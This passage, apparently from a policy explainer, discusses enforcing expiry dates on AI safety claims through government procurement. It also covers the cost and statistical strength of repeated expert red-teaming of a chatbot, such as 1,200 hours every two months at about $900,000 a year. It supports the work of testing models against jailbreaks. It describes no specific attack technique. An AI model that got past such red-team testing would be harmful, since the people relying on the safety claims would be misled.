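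Buyers could enforce the expiry dates. The federal government plans to do this for SHA-1 by refusing to buy modules that use it after 2030. FAR.AI suggests that governments make its Minimal Standard a condition of public purchases. Governments could also ask for an unexpired claim.

Repeating the full 1,200 hours every two months would cost about $900,000 a year for each version of the chatbot. A company could reduce this by rerunning saved attacks automatically and paying experts for a shorter round of new ones, but the shorter round would support a weaker claim. If experts found no break in 300 new hours, the company could claim only that finding one takes more than 100 hours on average, unless it could show that the earlier testing still applied.
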